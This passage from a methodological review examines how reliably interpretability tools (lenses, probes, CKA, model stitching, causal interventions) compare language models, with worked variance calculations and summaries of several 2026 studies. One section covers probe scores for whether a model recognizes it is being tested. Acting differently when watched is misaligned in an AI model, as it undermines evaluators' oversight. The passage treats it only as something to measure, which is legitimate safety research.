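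The part of a model's preferences that was the same across all instruments had a variance of 0.0279. The part that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, which is 87.6% of the two combined. To check whether noise alone could explain this share, Hung simulated 200 data sets in which the instrument had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in those simulations and was below 36.5% in 95% of them.

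The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in a model's measured preferences that would carry over to new instruments and repetitions:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mi}/n_i + \sigma^2_e/(n_i n_r)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the part the instruments agree on, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ the part that depends on the instrument, and $\sigma^2_e$ the variation between repetitions (0.3279 in this study). The number of instruments is $n_i$ and the number of repetitions is $n_r$. With five of each, $G$ is 0.348, and with one of each it is 0.051. Doubling the repetitions to ten would raise $G$ from five-of-each to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

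These figures come from five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many missing scores for the analysis. Hung also standardized each model's scores on each instrument, so the result reflects how a model orders the outcomes, not the overall strength of its scores. The average also hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight and zero for four others, including weight deletion. A lens study should likewise report its results for each word.

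Similar instruments gave similar results. The forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the prediction of that choice, and the numerical intensity scale correlated at 0.86 with the verbal one. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical scale and at −0.29 with the verbal scale.

### The same calculation for an invented lens study

Suppose researchers measure the depth at which an answer appears in several models, using several lenses. Differences between models that hold for every lens have a variance of 0.02, differences that depend on the pairing of model and lens have a variance of 0.05, and there is no other noise. With one lens,

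$$G = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.05} = 0.29$$

With four lenses, the second variance shrinks to 0.0125 and the coefficient rises to 0.62. It would take ten lenses to reach 0.80.

This assumes that the lenses are a fair sample of possible instruments, but the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all use the model's own unembedding. Suppose 0.03 of the 0.05 model variance comes from the unembedding. That part is the same across all the lenses, so the analysis counts it as a difference between models. With a model-by-lens variance of 0.02, the coefficient for four lenses comes out at 0.91, but the correct value is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.03 + 0.005), or 0.36. Adding lenses of the same kind can therefore make a comparison look more reliable than it is.

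Nobody seems to have estimated these variances for real lenses. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) compares how strongly a signal shows at each token under the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. The rank correlations in two models were between 0.32 and 0.60. The lenses therefore disagree to some extent about tokens within a model, but this may or may not extend to differences between models.

Any estimate from only a few models would be rough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 from five models on safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

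### Scores that use no vocabulary

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) comes closest to such an analysis of hidden states. Noël studied scores that are supposed to show how well a model recognizes that it is being tested. To compute them, researchers average the hidden states for prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds. This method does not use the unembedding.

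Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the coefficient for a single pair was 0.018. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, so one could report that larger models are better or worse at recognizing tests. Using more test items could raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while using more pairs could raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models in one family, and their magnitudes didn't carry over to two other model series, although the model's share of the variance was small there too.

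Methods that avoid the vocabulary therefore still depend on the instrument, but in different ways. They are useful as a check because two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

| Method | What it measures | New dependence | What agreement with a lens would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether a simple classifier can recover a property from the hidden state | Training examples and their labels | The state contains the property, so the reading isn't only an effect of the unembedding |
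| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether two models arrange the same prompts in a similar way | The prompts, and the directions with the most variance | The layers are similar or different overall, but not in which concept |
| Model stitching | Whether one model can continue from another's hidden state | A trained map between the models | Another model can use what the lens found |
| Causal intervention | Whether changing the state changes the output | The replacement state and the size of the change | The model uses what the lens found |

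### Probes that respond to something else

A probe can predict its target almost perfectly and still measure something else as well. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with two scores for restaurant reviews. Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service, and $N$ be 1 if it praises the food. The scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ are both perfectly accurate, because each ranks every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't. But only the second changes when someone rewrites the sentence about the food.

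Klein looked for this problem in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. There were four combinations of a target and a *nuisance*, an attribute that the probe should ignore:

- praise for the service, with praise for the food as the nuisance
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender
- negative sentiment in product reviews, with words such as "not"
- negative sentiment in product reviews, with words such as "I"

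In the main experiment, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. Klein then changed only the nuisance and measured how far the score moved. A shift of 1 means the edit moved the score as much as a real change in the target. Among probes for Qwen whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, edits about the food shifted the service score by 0.54 to 0.83. Gender edits shifted the occupation score by 0.09 to 0.42, and first-person edits shifted the sentiment score by 0.11 to 0.22. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically shifted the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

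A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how sensitive it was to the nuisance, as the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. The training data mattered much more. When target and nuisance were unrelated in training, the average shift nearly vanished in three of the settings and shrank in the restaurant reviews. Choosing probes by their accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagree also reduced the shift in most cases, with little loss of overall accuracy.

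The edits are a weak point of the study. Two language models checked whether each edit changed only the nuisance, and just 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews passed both checks. Filtering the edits differently changed the size of the effect for these reviews, but hardly changed which probes were most sensitive.

The most worrying result for comparisons between models is that the same training recipe produced probes that behaved differently in Gemma and Qwen. On the restaurant reviews, the Gemma probes shifted by 0.25 to 0.63, less than the equivalent Qwen probes. Probes therefore also need an invariance test before they can serve as the matching score $M$.

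Klein's test would also work on lenses. To measure whether a model's middle layers hold an English word, one could change the language of the instructions while keeping the word and the requested output language the same. If the probability of English moves almost as much as it does when the requested output language changes, the reading partly reflects the instructions. Repeating the test with a probe would show whether it agrees with the lens only because both respond to the prompt.

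Disagreement between a probe and a lens is also hard to interpret. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicts how long people look at words, using either hidden states or logit-lens scores from the same layers, and the results differ. The paper warns that this difference may partly reflect what a linear method can extract from the hidden states, not only what they contain.

### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

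CKA compares two models without decoding anything. One runs $n$ prompts through both models and collects one hidden state per prompt from each, as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. After subtracting the average of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is between 0 and 1. The models can have different widths, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of states changes nothing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the state at the last input token, which gives one state per prompt however a tokenizer splits the text.

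Stretching a representation along one direction changes the CKA score, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. Suppose one model has two uncorrelated features with equal variance, and a second model is identical except that its first feature is three times as large. A linear probe could extract the same information from both models, but the CKA between them is 0.78.

Rogue dimensions can cause the opposite error. Suppose two models have two features each. They share one feature, which is ten times as large as the other, and their smaller features are unrelated. CKA is then 0.9999, although the models share only half their features. A concept that a lens detects may therefore hardly affect CKA if it lies along a direction with little variance.

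CKA is therefore better for checking claims about whole layers than claims about words. If a lens shows two models diverging sharply at layer 20 while CKA stays high there, the lens reading may be wrong, but the CKA score is also in doubt until someone recomputes it without the largest directions. A high score also doesn't show that two models compute an answer in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 models and reports that they can have similar representations but differ in their reasoning.

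### Continuing one model's computation in another

Model stitching runs one model up to some layer, maps its hidden state into the space of a second model, and runs the second model's remaining layers on the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists it as the counterpart of transplantation in psychology.

Researchers could use a third model to check a claim that model A holds an answer at layer 20 and model B does not. They would transfer the layer-20 state from each model into the third model's last few layers, where little computation remains. If the claim is right, the third model should give the answer from A's state but not from B's. Both states then go through the same unembedding and vocabulary, which ordinary lens comparisons don't allow.

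This method requires a trained map for each model. As with the tuned lens, a map can learn to predict the answer from clues in the state instead of carrying over an answer already there. Researchers should therefore keep the map simple, train it on text that doesn't contain the tested facts, and repeat the test with an untrained model as a control. Tokenizers still matter a little, because the two models have states at the same point in a text only where both tokenizers place a boundary.

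### Changing the state and observing the output

Probes, CKA and stitching don't show whether a model itself uses the information in its hidden states. For that, one has to intervene. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a part of a model as the share of performance that disappears when one replaces the part's activity with reference values:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after replacement}}{\text{performance before}}$$

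If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. A fall from 60% to 15% in another model gives the same score, so the ratio adjusts for the models' different starting points.

Dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy gives a score that doesn't adjust for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that loses all relevant information still gets about 25% right. The score is then 0.69 for a model that started at 80% and 0.58 for one that started at 60%, although both depended completely on the removed part. Subtracting 25 points from every accuracy before calculating the score gives 1 for both.

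The choice of replacement values also matters. Setting a hidden state to zero can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the concept, while a state from another prompt is more natural but brings its own content. Copying experiments like those of Qian and Scherrer use states from other prompts. They depend less on a lens than experiments that add or remove a direction found by the lens, since a biased lens would also bias the choice of direction.

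*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with interventions on features. One intervention often changes several behaviors, it may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and different features can appear to control the same behavior. In one case the paper cites, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data did not carry over to web text. So if an intervention confirms a lens reading in one model and fails in another, the second model may still use the concept. Before concluding that it doesn't, researchers should at least test several prompts and replacement states in both models, and check that unrelated replacements of the same size have less effect.
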